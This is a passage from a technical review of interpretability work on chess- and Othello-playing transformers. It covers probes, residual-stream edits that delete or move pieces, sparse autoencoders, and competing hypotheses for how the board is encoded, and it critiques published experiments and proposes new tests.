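To test whether the networks use this information, Karvonen deleted pieces from 5,000 positions. In each position, he found the piece the model was about to move and subtracted its direction from the residual stream at several layers:

h' = h − αw

For example, w could be the direction for "my pawn on c2", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. He left the text of the game unchanged, sampled five moves, and checked whether each was legal on the original board and on the board without the piece.

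| Model | Edit | Legal on original board | Legal with piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | None | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Piece direction subtracted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | None | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Piece direction subtracted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The rise from about 41% to over 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. An edit that only stopped the network from moving the pawn on c2 would score close to 100% without changing the network's representation of what is on c2, because nearly all its other likely moves would still be legal without the pawn, except where the pawn was shielding the king.

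The scores on the original board are more informative because they show that the edit changes where other pieces can go, which simply suppressing one piece's moves would not do. After the edit, the 16-layer model's moves are legal 6.6 percentage points less often on the original board than on the edited one. At least 6.6% of its moves must therefore be legal only with the piece gone, because they land on its square or pass through it. Without the edit, such moves make up at most 0.1%. For the 8-layer model, the figures are at least 8.6% with the edit and at most 0.2% without it.

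It is less clear what the network now represents on c2. Landing there would be legal if the square were empty, but also if an opposing piece stood on it. Subtracting the pawn direction makes "pawn" less likely but doesn't specifically select "empty". Karvonen also tried adding the direction for an empty square, but got his best results without it.

The strength of the edit matters too. When he searched a range of strengths in each position for one that worked, about 98% of moves were legal, which he treats as an upper bound. He also tried adjusting the strength, α, so that the probe's score for the piece would always drop to −10. This did one to two percentage points worse than using a single fixed strength. If the probe's score measured how strongly the network represents a piece, we would expect the adjusted edits to work better.

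Deleting the pawn on c2 also lowered the probes' confidence about other pawns. If w′ is the direction for another pawn, the edit changes that pawn's score by −α(w′·w), so the directions for different pawns must overlap. They might overlap because they share a "pawn" vector, because the network has to fit many facts into 512 dimensions, or because pawn positions are correlated. The side effect alone can't distinguish these explanations.

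### Sparse autoencoders on chess and Othello

Probes find only the facts that a researcher has labeled. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked whether sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, would find the same facts. They used two 8-layer models, one for chess and one for Othello, and trained more than 500 autoencoders on each model's activations after layer 6. For the chess model, they used the activation at the token just before White's move.

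They used two measures. For coverage, they took each fact, such as "a knight on f3", found the dictionary feature that detected it best, and averaged the F1 scores over all such facts. For reconstruction, they collected every feature that indicated a fact with at least 95% precision, and predicted the fact whenever any of these features was active. The best scores were:

| Game and measure | Autoencoder, untrained network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
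|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In chess models, the best single dictionary feature for a fact about the board is often a poor detector of it, but many features together recover most of the board. This would happen if each feature detected a common arrangement of pieces, so that it was usually right when active but missed the same piece in other arrangements. A fact that a probe reads along one direction can therefore be spread over several dictionary features. Dictionary training penalises using many features at once, which favours features for pieces that often appear together, so this spread isn't evidence that the fact needs several dimensions.

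### A 12-layer model

The most detailed chess results come from the 12-layer, 768-wide model of Davis and colleagues, which they trained on 94 million Lichess games. It recommended legal moves 99.9% of the time, and most of its errors came right after pawn promotions. They also trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features for each layer and fitted a second set of probes to those features. The accuracy per square was:

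| Layer | Probe on activations | Probe on autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 78% | – |
| 1 | 82% | 77% |
| 2 | 85% | 78% |
| 3 | 90% | 78% |
| 4 | 92% | 78% |
| 5 | 93% | 78% |
| 6 | 95% | 79% |
| 7 | 95% | 81% |
| 8 | 95% | 84% |
| 9 | 94% | 87% |
| 10 | 93% | 88% |
| 11 | 93% | 87% |
| 12 | 94% | 87% |

An accuracy of 95% means about three wrong squares per board, far more than in Karvonen's models. The difference doesn't prove that this network tracks the board less well, because Davis and colleagues took their probe data from the last five tokens of each game, when most pieces have left their starting squares, whereas Karvonen used moves from throughout the game. The notation may also matter, because only Karvonen's shows which type of piece moves.

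The autoencoders' reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original activations, yet probes on the autoencoders' features were much less accurate than probes on those activations. In the first five layers, they did no better than a probe given only the embedding. The board may account for a small part of an activation's length, so a close reconstruction can still lose much of the information about the board. Davis and colleagues put more weight on another explanation, that the autoencoder combines unrelated pieces in one feature. But a linear probe that can use all 12,288 features should be able to undo some of this mixing, so lost information probably also contributes.

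### Nearly half a million edits

Davis and colleagues edited the network at every fifth token from the 5th to the 35th, which covers roughly the second to the ninth move. At each point, they took the square the network most favoured and subtracted the direction for the piece on it:

h' = h − 0.5 |LayerNorm(h)| w / |w|

LayerNorm(h) is the activation after the network's usual rescaling, so the edit is half as long as the rescaled activation. They judged the result by legal move probability mass, their term for the total probability of every token that could form part of a legal move. This measure uses the whole output distribution rather than a handful of sampled moves.

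Their main experiment had 498,058 edits. The 0.410 in the table comes from a separate run of 403,848 edits that followed the same procedure.

| Change to the activation | Board used to judge legality | Mean probability on legal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.997 |
| None | Piece removed | 0.410 |
| Piece direction subtracted | Piece removed | 0.888 |
| Activation from six tokens later added | Original | 0.550 |
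| Activation from six tokens later added | Six tokens later | 0.620 |

In a control experiment, adding random vectors of the same length as the probe edits left the network's most probable token unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe edits. The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain the effect. However, random vectors are a weak control. A stricter one would subtract the direction for a different piece on a different square, like the placebo direction in *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*.

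Davis and colleagues added a later activation to the current one and got poor results, which they attribute to the later activation containing too much information. But because they added it instead of replacing the current activation, the network received a mixture of two boards. Swapping only one square would be a fairer comparison.

The caution about Karvonen's edits applies here too, because an edit that only suppressed the favoured square would score close to 1. The measure is also a weak test of piece types. When the next token is a starting square, that square counts as legal if the piece on it has any legal move, so a network that confused a bishop with a knight could still score well.

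The fixed strength may have lowered the score. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, varied the multiplier η, which is 0.5 in the formula above, over the first 25 moves of 500 games. At a suitable strength, such as 0.3, edits after the first move put an average of 0.92 on legal tokens, but the range of strengths that worked was narrow. They estimate its centre at move x as

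η = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ

This gives about 0.56 at the first move and 0.30 by the fifth, so a fixed value of 0.5 is probably too strong for most positions in the larger experiment.

Edits that removed a black queen from White's back row worked worst, especially on a1. Davis and colleagues suggest that this is because black pawns promote on that row and the network handles promotions poorly, since they are rare. An average over all pieces and squares can hide such failures.

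Davis and colleagues' headline comparison gives a success rate of 88% for probe edits and 41% for edits based on sparse autoencoders. But the unedited network already scores 41.0% on the same measure, so the autoencoder edits achieved almost nothing. Their improvement over no edit was statistically significant, but Davis and colleagues agree that it was too small to matter in practice.

### Moving two black pawns

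One example gives better evidence that an edit can change the position. After the moves e2e4 and d7d5, White's pawn on e4 can capture Black's pawn on d5, and the network puts 75.8% of its probability on this. Davis and colleagues then added the vector

u = w(d7) + w(e5) − w(d5) − w(e7)

where each w is the direction for a black pawn on that square. In effect, this returns the d5 pawn to d7 and advances the e7 pawn to e5. White's e4 pawn now has nothing to capture and a pawn blocking its path.

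After the edit, the network assigned 76% probability to moving the d2 pawn and almost none to moving the e4 pawn. The edit did not touch the direction for the e4 pawn, so suppressing one piece along its own direction can't explain this result. To stop moving that pawn, the network had to combine the new positions of the black pawns with the rules for how a white pawn moves.

However, the edited board is the position after 1.e4 e5, where human players most often continue with Nf3. The edited network strongly favored the d2 pawn, so its activation may differ in important ways from the one produced by the real moves e2e4 and e7e5. Comparing the two output distributions would be a stronger test than checking whether the predicted move is legal, and it would be easy to repeat on thousands of positions where different moves lead to the desired board.

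### The best layer to edit

The probes of Davis and colleagues were most accurate around layers 7 and 8, but their edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. Edits to the embedding or to layer 1 had very little effect, and success declined after layer 7. Karvonen had found a similar mismatch in his 8-layer model, where the best layer for reading was 6. Editing one layer at a time gave these rates of legal moves:

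| Layer edited | Legal with piece removed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

This model scored 41.0% without an edit. Edits at layers 1 and 2 therefore damaged the output, while an edit at layer 8 barely changed the score.

Davis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the order of computation. In the earliest layers, the network has not yet worked out the board, so there is little to edit. In the last layers, it has already used the board to choose a move. This is plausible, but the way they scale edits may account for part of the late decline. LayerNorm gives activations roughly the same length at every layer, whereas the residual stream usually grows as layers add to it. An edit of fixed length would therefore change the activation proportionally less in later layers.

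### The same position reached by different moves

A representation of the board should depend on the position, not on the order of the moves that produced it. For example, 1.d4 d5 2.c4 and 1.c4 d5 2.d4 lead to the same arrangement of pieces. Davis and colleagues tested this with 200,000 move sequences. They kept positions that at least ten sequences had reached and measured the cosine similarity between the activations at the ends of those sequences.

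At the embedding, the similarity for matching positions was 0.04 higher than for pairs in general. The difference rose to 0.24 at layer 1, 0.40 at layer 4, 0.54 at layer 7 and 0.70 at layer 12, and was statistically significant at every layer. Davis and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is path independent.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Sequences that reach the same position usually have the same number of moves and the same player to move, and they often share their last move, unlike most pairs from the general population. A position that occurs ten times in 200,000 sequences is also likely to come from the opening. A better comparison would use pairs of different positions reached after the same number of moves, with the same final token. In the last layers, activations may also be similar because the network predicts similar next moves.

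Two games that reach the same arrangement of pieces shouldn't produce identical activations. Their castling rights can differ, for instance, because a king that has moved and returned can no longer castle. Karvonen's networks also encoded the players' strength. A probe of his 16-layer model distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a model with random weights. On boards that began with 20 random moves, adding a vector for high skill raised the model's win rate against Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. An activation therefore contains both the board and other facts that affect the next move, and a good subspace for a square should leave out those other facts.

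### Piece type plus colour

Davis and colleagues also make a claim about structure among the directions. They trained one probe for piece type and another for colour, and compared them with the main probe, which predicts both at once. They state that

w(white knight) ≈ w(white) + w(knight)

and likewise for the other pieces. Their preprint from January 2026 supports this with heat maps of cosine similarity, and reports that the highest values occur where the type and colour match the piece. It gives no figure in the text for how close the match is. The journal article from March repeats the claim but leaves out the analysis.

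The size of the cosine matters, because a peak in the right place would appear even without shared parts. Suppose the 12 pieces on a square had unit vectors at right angles to each other. Suppose also that the "knight" direction were the average of the two knight vectors, and the "white" direction the average of the six white vectors. The cosines with the white knight's vector would then be:

| Sum | Cosine with white knight |
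|---|---|
| White + knight | 0.73 |
| Black + knight | 0.55 |
| White + another type | 0.18 |
| Black + another type | 0 |

The correct sum is still the best match, even though the pieces have nothing in common. Trained probes won't learn exact averages, but the example shows that only a cosine well above 0.73 would be good evidence for the claim.

A more direct test would check whether the white knight's direction minus the black knight's equals the white bishop's minus the black bishop's, as it should if colour and type add. In the example without shared parts, these two differences are at right angles. Even if colour and type added exactly on one square, that wouldn't show whether the model uses the same vector for "knight" on f3 and g5.

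### Colour labels and mine/yours labels

The studies seem to give conflicting results about which labels work. After Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes of OthelloGPT failed to classify pieces by colour, Karvonen labelled chess pieces as "mine" and "yours". Davis and colleagues labelled them as white and black, and their probes also worked.

The probes' training data resolves the conflict. In the data for Karvonen's White-move probes, "mine" always means white, so the mine/yours labels and the colour labels divide the examples in the same way. Davis and colleagues trained five probes for each square and layer, one for each phase of a full move: White's starting square, White's destination, Black's starting square, Black's destination, and promotions by either player. In every phase except promotion, the same player always chooses the next token. The change of sign that makes a colour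 probe fail in Othello therefore can't arise.

So neither set of probes shows whether the network distinguishes white from black or the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Davis and colleagues argue that chess differs from Othello because the two sides follow very different strategies. White and black pawns also move in opposite directions, which makes colour useful for the network to track. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable autoencoder features typically described the board from the perspective of the player to move, such as "my king is pinned". The autoencoders had no labels that could have led to this description.

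Researchers could use the existing probes to help settle the question by comparing the direction for a white knight on f3 on White's turn with the two knight directions for f3 on Black's turn. If it is closer to the white knight's direction, the network probably represents pieces by colour. If it is closer to the black knight's, ownership is the better description, because each of those two knights belongs to the player whose turn it is.

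### From moves to the board

Accurate probes don't explain how the network infers what the notation omits. To do this, it may have to trace a piece through several earlier moves. Mei (2025), in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, studied a transformer that reads moves written in the style of "Nf3" and proposed an algorithm by which it computes the board. If confirmed, such an algorithm could identify the directions in which each layer writes the board, whereas probes find only directions for reading it.

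### What edits along one direction leave untested

After Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn, his probe no longer detected it, but a new probe trained on the edited activations might still detect it, as happened with gender in BERT. An edit can change the network's moves even if plenty of information about the original piece remains elsewhere in the activation.

The large experiments also test removing pieces much more thoroughly than replacing them. Replacement would test whether an edit can produce a particular piece, which deletion doesn't. For example, if an edit changed a bishop to a knight on the same square, the network would have to stop predicting diagonal moves and start predicting knight moves. A subspace swap between two real games could make this edit.

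Neither Karvonen nor Davis and colleagues fitted a subspace for the contents of a chess square and measured its leakage, so their results don't show whether the directions that work for editing contain everything the network represents about a square. Others may have made this measurement.

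## What subspace results would say about how a chess board is stored

The accurate chess probes are compatible with at least three ways of storing a position in one activation. These differ in what the directions have in common.

- Separate codes: each square has its own direction for each piece. The knight's direction on f3 has no special relation to the bishop's on f3 or to the knight's on g5.
- Additive codes: on each square, the network adds one vector for "occupied", one for the piece's colour and one for its type. Every square has its own set of these vectors.
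- A shared code: all squares use the same piece vectors, and the network binds each piece vector to a vector for its square, as in a TPR.

### Counting dimensions

Thirteen labels take up at most 12 dimensions after centring. Pawns can't stand on the first or last row, so the 16 squares there have only 11 possible contents and need 10 dimensions. Separate codes for the whole board therefore need

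48 × 12 + 16 × 10 = 736

dimensions. An additive code needs one dimension to separate occupied squares from empty ones, one for colour and five for the six types of piece. That makes seven, or six on squares without pawns, and the total is

48 × 7 + 16 × 6 = 432

For a shared code, the total is the number of square dimensions times the number of piece dimensions. All three counts are calculated, not measured in a network.

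The additive and shared descriptions can both be true, because the first relates the pieces on one square and the second relates the squares to each other. A shared code whose piece vectors are additive would need at most 64 × 7 = 448 dimensions. As the Othello probes showed, a shared code makes a testable claim about the directions only if it uses fewer than 64 independent square vectors.

Karvonen's models have a width of 512, which is 224 dimensions fewer than the 736 that separate codes would need. A shared code that used all 12 piece dimensions would have room for 42 square dimensions in that width. Davis and colleagues' model has a width of 768, so separate codes would leave only 32 dimensions for castling rights, the players' skill, the next move and everything else.

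It would be a mistake to rule out separate codes in Karvonen's models on these grounds. There are 736 ways to put one piece on one square, but a position contains at most 32 pieces. If an empty square adds nothing to the activation, each position is a sum of at most 32 of the 736 vectors. The vectors can't all be at right angles in 512 dimensions, but they can overlap a little without causing many errors. When 736 unit vectors are spread as evenly as possible, the squared cosines between one of them and all the others add up to

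736/512 − 1 ≈ 0.44

With 31 other pieces on the board, the interference in one piece's score then has a standard deviation of about

√(0.44 × 31/735) ≈ 0.14

The piece itself contributes 1, so a threshold of 0.5 is more than three standard deviations from the expected value, whether the piece is present or absent. This assumes that the overlaps have random signs and that the pieces are placed independently, but the second assumption is false for real positions.

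Networks narrower than either count can track the board almost perfectly. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trained several architectures to output the exact state of a chess game from its moves, described by 75 labels. A transformer of width 384 got all 75 labels right at 98.15% of time steps. At width 256, a transformer did so at 67.15% of steps, and Mamba-3, a recurrent architecture, at 93.58%. Width alone therefore doesn't explain the transformer's lower score, and the wider transformers also had more layers. Because these networks were trained directly to output the exact board, they may store it more compactly than a network trained only to predict moves.

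### What each hypothesis predicts

Since the counts can't decide between the hypotheses, the evidence has to come from tests on which they disagree.

| Test | Separate codes | Additive codes | Shared code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding one square at increasing rank | Improves up to 12 dimensions | Stops improving at 7 | Stops at the size of the piece code |
| Overlap between two squares' subspaces | No special overlap between matching pieces | No special overlap between matching pieces | Matching pieces overlap most |
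| Predicting a piece left out of training on one square | Fails | Works if the other colour was included there | Works from other squares |
| Leakage after removing the best 7 dimensions for a square | Substantial | Little | Depends on the size of the piece code |
| Changing a white bishop to a white knight | Needs examples of both on that square | Works with the difference between the black pieces there | Works with the difference learned on other squares |

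Accuracy is a poor measure for the first test. Thirteen points at the corners of a 12-dimensional figure can project onto 13 points around a circle, so if the activations contain little noise, a linear probe can identify every piece from two dimensions. Accuracy could therefore level off at rank 7 even if the codes are separate. Held-out log loss, which penalises a probe for giving the correct label a low probability, is more sensitive to the margins shrinking as dimensions are removed. Under additive codes, log loss should stop improving at seven dimensions, as long as activations vary in the same way around each piece's mean.

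The size of the angles between subspaces also can't distinguish a shared code from separate codes for each square. If separate 12-dimensional codes for all 64 squares are spread evenly through 512 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine over matched pairs of directions in two squares' subspaces is about 0.09. A shared code with 42 evenly spread square dimensions gives almost the same figure. The two codes differ in which directions overlap. In a shared code, the vector for a white knight on f3 overlaps with the vector for a white knight on g5 and much less with those for other pieces on g5. The side effect of Karvonen's c2 edit on other pawns fits this pattern but doesn't establish it.

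Leaving out a piece gives a sharper test. Let w(N, f3) be what a white knight on f3 adds to the activation, and write black pieces in lower case. An additive code predicts

w(N, f3) = w(n, f3) + w(B, f3) − w(b, f3)

so the black knight and the two bishops determine the white knight's vector. If a researcher leaves out knights of both colours, f3 no longer provides any information about how knights differ from other pieces, and the prediction fails.

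A shared code can still make a prediction from the other squares. If it has fewer than 64 square dimensions, some square vectors are combinations of others, for example

r(f3) = a₁r(s₁) + a₂r(s₂) + …

The knight's vectors must then follow the same formula:

w(N, f3) = a₁w(N, s₁) + a₂w(N, s₂) + …

The researcher can learn the coefficients from pawns, bishops and other pieces, then use them for the knight. If the 64 square vectors span only 42 dimensions, there are 22 independent linear relations among them, but there are none if the vectors are all independent. A failed prediction would therefore count against a compressed shared code but couldn't rule out every way in which squares might use related piece codes.

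Leakage stays above chance even after removing everything the network stores specifically for f3, because a new probe can infer something about f3 from the rest of the board. If White's two original knights are on other squares, for instance, a white knight on f3 is very unlikely. The right baseline is the accuracy of a linear classifier given the true contents of the other 63 squares. LEACE can push leakage below this baseline, but only by damaging the codes for other squares. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, the retrained probe's accuracy fell to 33%, so two dimensions per square captured nearly everything a linear probe could use. The equivalent chess test should compare removing seven dimensions with removing 12. Naowarat and colleagues recommend checking both retention and leakage before drawing conclusions about a concept's structure, and this check is especially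 important for the comparison of angles.

### An experiment to separate them

Combining the prediction of a missing piece with an edit would test all three hypotheses on the same activations. Davis and colleagues' model suits this test because its notation doesn't name the moving piece. After the model has read "f3" as a starting square, its probabilities for the destination show whether it treats the piece there as a knight or a bishop.

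1. Collect activations at the end of Black's moves, so that White is always the player to move and labels for colour can't change sign. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trains its chess probes only on the last token of each move, on the grounds that the network should treat the move as complete only then. This is usually the destination square, or the new piece's type when a pawn promotes.
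2. Set aside every position with a white knight on f3. In a second version, set aside every position with a knight of either colour there.
3. Fit each of the three descriptions to the remaining positions by predicting the activation from the whole board. This separates what a knight adds from what its usual companions add.
4. Use each fitted description to predict the vector for a white knight on f3, and compare it with the vector estimated from the positions set aside.
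5. Take new positions with a white bishop on f3, subtract the bishop's vector and add the predicted knight's vector. Then supply "f3" as the next starting square, with the same edit at that token, and see whether knight moves replace bishop moves.
6. Repeat this for many pieces and squares, choosing edits that leave a legal position.

If both versions fail, separate codes are the best of the three explanations. If only the first succeeds, the evidence favours additive codes, and if both succeed, it favours a shared code. The shared piece vectors could also be additive. To test that, the researcher could leave white knights out of the data for every square and check whether black knights and the other pieces still predict them.

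The edit needs a positive control, because a network might have used the bishop in later calculations that the edit doesn't reach. This control uses the vector estimated from real white knights on f3. If that vector doesn't produce knight moves either, the failure of a predicted vector isn't evidence about the code. A further check is to replace the whole activation with one from a game that has a knight on f3. As a negative control, an edit of the same length to another square should not change the destinations from f3.

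A change in the piece's predicted destinations also doesn't prove that it has kept its colour. If the edit had made the piece on f3 black, White's other pieces could capture it, so the researcher should check that the model still doesn't predict moves by those pieces to f3. The edited output should also resemble the output for a similar real position with a white knight on that square.

As a control for the fit, a researcher can shuffle the names of the pieces independently on each square, without changing the activations. Separate codes should fit as well as before, because they don't rely on names matching across squares, but a shared code should fit much worse. If the shuffle changes only the types, and does so in the same way for both colours, additive codes should also keep their fit. Neither shuffle changes the rank of the ordinary probe, so they can distinguish shared structure from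 low rank. On the first and last rows, the shuffle has to leave out pawns.

Results for single squares should be reported with results for whole boards. In *Chess-World-Model*, the transformer of width 256 got 99.22% of labels right and 67.15% of states fully correct. If errors were independent, only about 56% of states would be fully correct. Errors therefore tend to occur together, as we would expect when a network loses track of one piece and gets two squares wrong.

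### Correlated pieces can make the rank look too low

Suppose two facts are each true in half of all positions and agree in 95% of them. A network might store them along two directions at right angles. A probe limited to one dimension can read the first fact and give the same answer for the second, for an average accuracy of 97.5%. A researcher who accepts a loss of up to three percentage points would conclude that one dimension is enough, although the network uses two.

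Chess games contain many facts like these, such as the positions of the king and rook after castling. Pieces that haven't moved are also correlated, because they are all on their starting squares early in the game. The dependence is exact for the kings because each side always has one. The 64 yes/no facts about where the white king stands therefore add up to 1 and can vary in only 63 dimensions. The same is true for Black, so real positions can fill at most 734 of the 736 dimensions, whatever code the network uses.

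A synthetic code shows how much of a low rank comes from correlations in the games. The researcher gives each of the 736 combinations of piece and square a separate random vector, encodes the same positions by adding the vectors for the pieces present, and adds enough noise to match the accuracy of the full probe on the network. If decoding from this code levels off at the same rank as decoding from the network, the correlations are enough to explain the low rank. If decoding from the network levels off at a lower rank, that would be evidence of extra compression. Lee and colleagues used a random code of this kind as a baseline for the geometry of Othello squares.

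Random vectors may be an unfairly weak baseline, because training could have spread the network's directions more evenly. On a full board in 512 dimensions, the standard deviation of the interference would be √(31/512) ≈ 0.25 for random vectors and 0.14 for evenly spread ones, so the researcher should try both kinds of synthetic code.

The same synthetic codes can also represent artificial boards on which each square gets its contents independently, at the frequencies found in real games. The network can't be tested on most of these boards because no legal sequence of moves leads to them, but a synthetic code can represent them anyway. The difference between the code's rank curves on real and artificial boards directly measures the effect of correlation between squares. The researcher should also run the full decoding analysis on synthetic additive and shared codes, because failing to find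 an additive code in the network is evidence against one only if the analysis can recognise an additive code when one is present.

Games of random legal moves would also weaken the correlations, but the network may track these unfamiliar positions less accurately, so the synthetic comparison is still needed.

### Models that receive the board

When a model uses one token per square, its design determines much of how the board is stored. Chessformer applies the same input weights to all 64 tokens, so a white knight starts with the same code on f3 and g5, and the network gets the square from the token's position. Monroe and colleagues also flip the board to the perspective of the player to move, so the input already distinguishes "mine" from "yours". Finding a shared piece code in the first layer would only confirm these design choices.

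The Leela network used in several interpretability studies also has far more room to store the pieces. Its width is 768, the same as in Davis and colleagues' model, but it has a separate activation of that width for each square. A single position therefore has 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers at each layer, and 736 dimensions for the pieces would take up little of that space.

The original question also applies to some models that receive the board as input. Maia-2, the model in *Playing Dumb*, makes its tokens from the channels of a convolutional network, so a token doesn't correspond to a square. Chessformer compresses all 64 tokens into one representation, which it uses to adjust which squares attend to each other. Monroe and colleagues found that these adjustments depend mainly on global features, such as the stage of the game, and less on where individual pieces are. A probe for all 64 squares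 might therefore do poorly on that representation even though the model's 64 tokens encode the board.

In most square-token models, it is more useful to ask where the network stores derived concepts, which it has to compute from the position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether Leela stores future moves on the squares involved in them. In puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker network doesn't, they replaced the activation on one square with its activation from a slightly altered position. At layer 10, doing this on the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the squares without an obvious role averaged only 0.55.

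These replacements change a whole token, so they locate information on a square without showing which dimensions hold it. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that compares the activations of pairs of squares, and it predicted the player's second move from the current position with 92% accuracy. The probe uses a product of two activations, so even a derived concept with a clear location may not correspond to one direction on one token.

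Other concepts appear on many squares. In their decomposition of Leela, Lin and colleagues found a feature in layer 5 that is active on squares a knight can reach, with 100% precision and 61.3% recall. In layer 14, one feature marks the destination of the model's preferred move, with 99.2% precision and 78.7% recall. Another is active on every square of positions that the model evaluates very favourably, with 89.9% precision. They attribute some of the low recall to several features each covering part of a concept that one chess rule describes. The subspace those features span might then be a better unit of analysis than any one of them.

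To erase a concept that is spread across squares, such as the model's evaluation, a researcher has to remove it from all 64 tokens and train the new probe on all of them. Removing it from only one token would leave copies on the others, and attention could restore it in the next layer. For a concept tied to a particular square, such as the squares a knight can reach, a researcher can test whether one subspace works on every token by fitting it without examples from one square, such as f3, and checking whether it still decodes the concept there.

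### Human concepts in the searchless transformer

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* tests broader derived concepts in the 270-million-parameter transformer that reads a FEN string. It takes positions from a set of 1,500 that experts had labelled by strategic theme. It covers six themes, including control of the centre and knight outposts, and records activations for the move the model selected. It also assembles 240 positions, 40 for each theme, from Chess960, a variant that randomises the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns.

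One probe used a sparse vector, which gives most of the activation's entries zero weight, and another was a logistic regression. Both were trained on standard chess, and the table shows their accuracy on the two kinds of position.

| Concept | Sparse vector, standard | Sparse vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queenside pawn advances | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
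| Kingside pawn advances | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

The paper describes the decline as 10–20% and takes it as evidence that the model relies on memorised patterns. But its figures show declines of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all its probes and concepts. Some decline would also be expected because the probes were trained only on standard positions. A probe on the plain board, like the baseline in *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, would show how much of the decline occurs without the network.

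The paper's larger claim is that the model's representations become "alien" in deeper layers as they become better suited to choosing moves. Probe accuracy for well-defined concepts was around 80–85% in the early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15. This decline shows that these probes get worse at detecting the concepts, but the network might have moved the information to other tokens or stored it in a nonlinear form.

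A third probe, a small neural network that reads all 79 tokens, should have caught such changes. But it scored only 57–67% on standard positions, below both simpler methods for every concept. Its input for each position is 79 × 1,024 = 80,896 numbers, and the collection has at most 1,500 positions to learn from. The low scores therefore probably reflect a shortage of data, and they provide little evidence about what the late layers contain.

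Work on Leela gives another reason to doubt that late layers stop representing human concepts. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed activations from intermediate layers into the part of the network that selects moves, so they did not need to train a new probe for each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Probes could still decode the winning continuation in these puzzles, and replacing activations on its squares still affected the output.

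The late layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones, and concepts such as king safety and threats described this shift well. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against this preference, it recovered 71.7% of the solutions it had discarded. Human concepts can therefore still help explain a late layer's choices. This result comes from a different network and a different measurement, so it doesn't refute the decline in the searchless transformer, but it does make it premature to call late layers "alien".

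Adding dimensions to a linear probe wouldn't settle how the board is stored, because each of the six concepts is a yes/no label. A stronger test would use many more positions, read all the tokens together, and compare linear and non-linear probes at each layer. If the non-linear probe stayed accurate in layer 15 while the linear one became less accurate, the network would have changed how it represents the concept without losing it.
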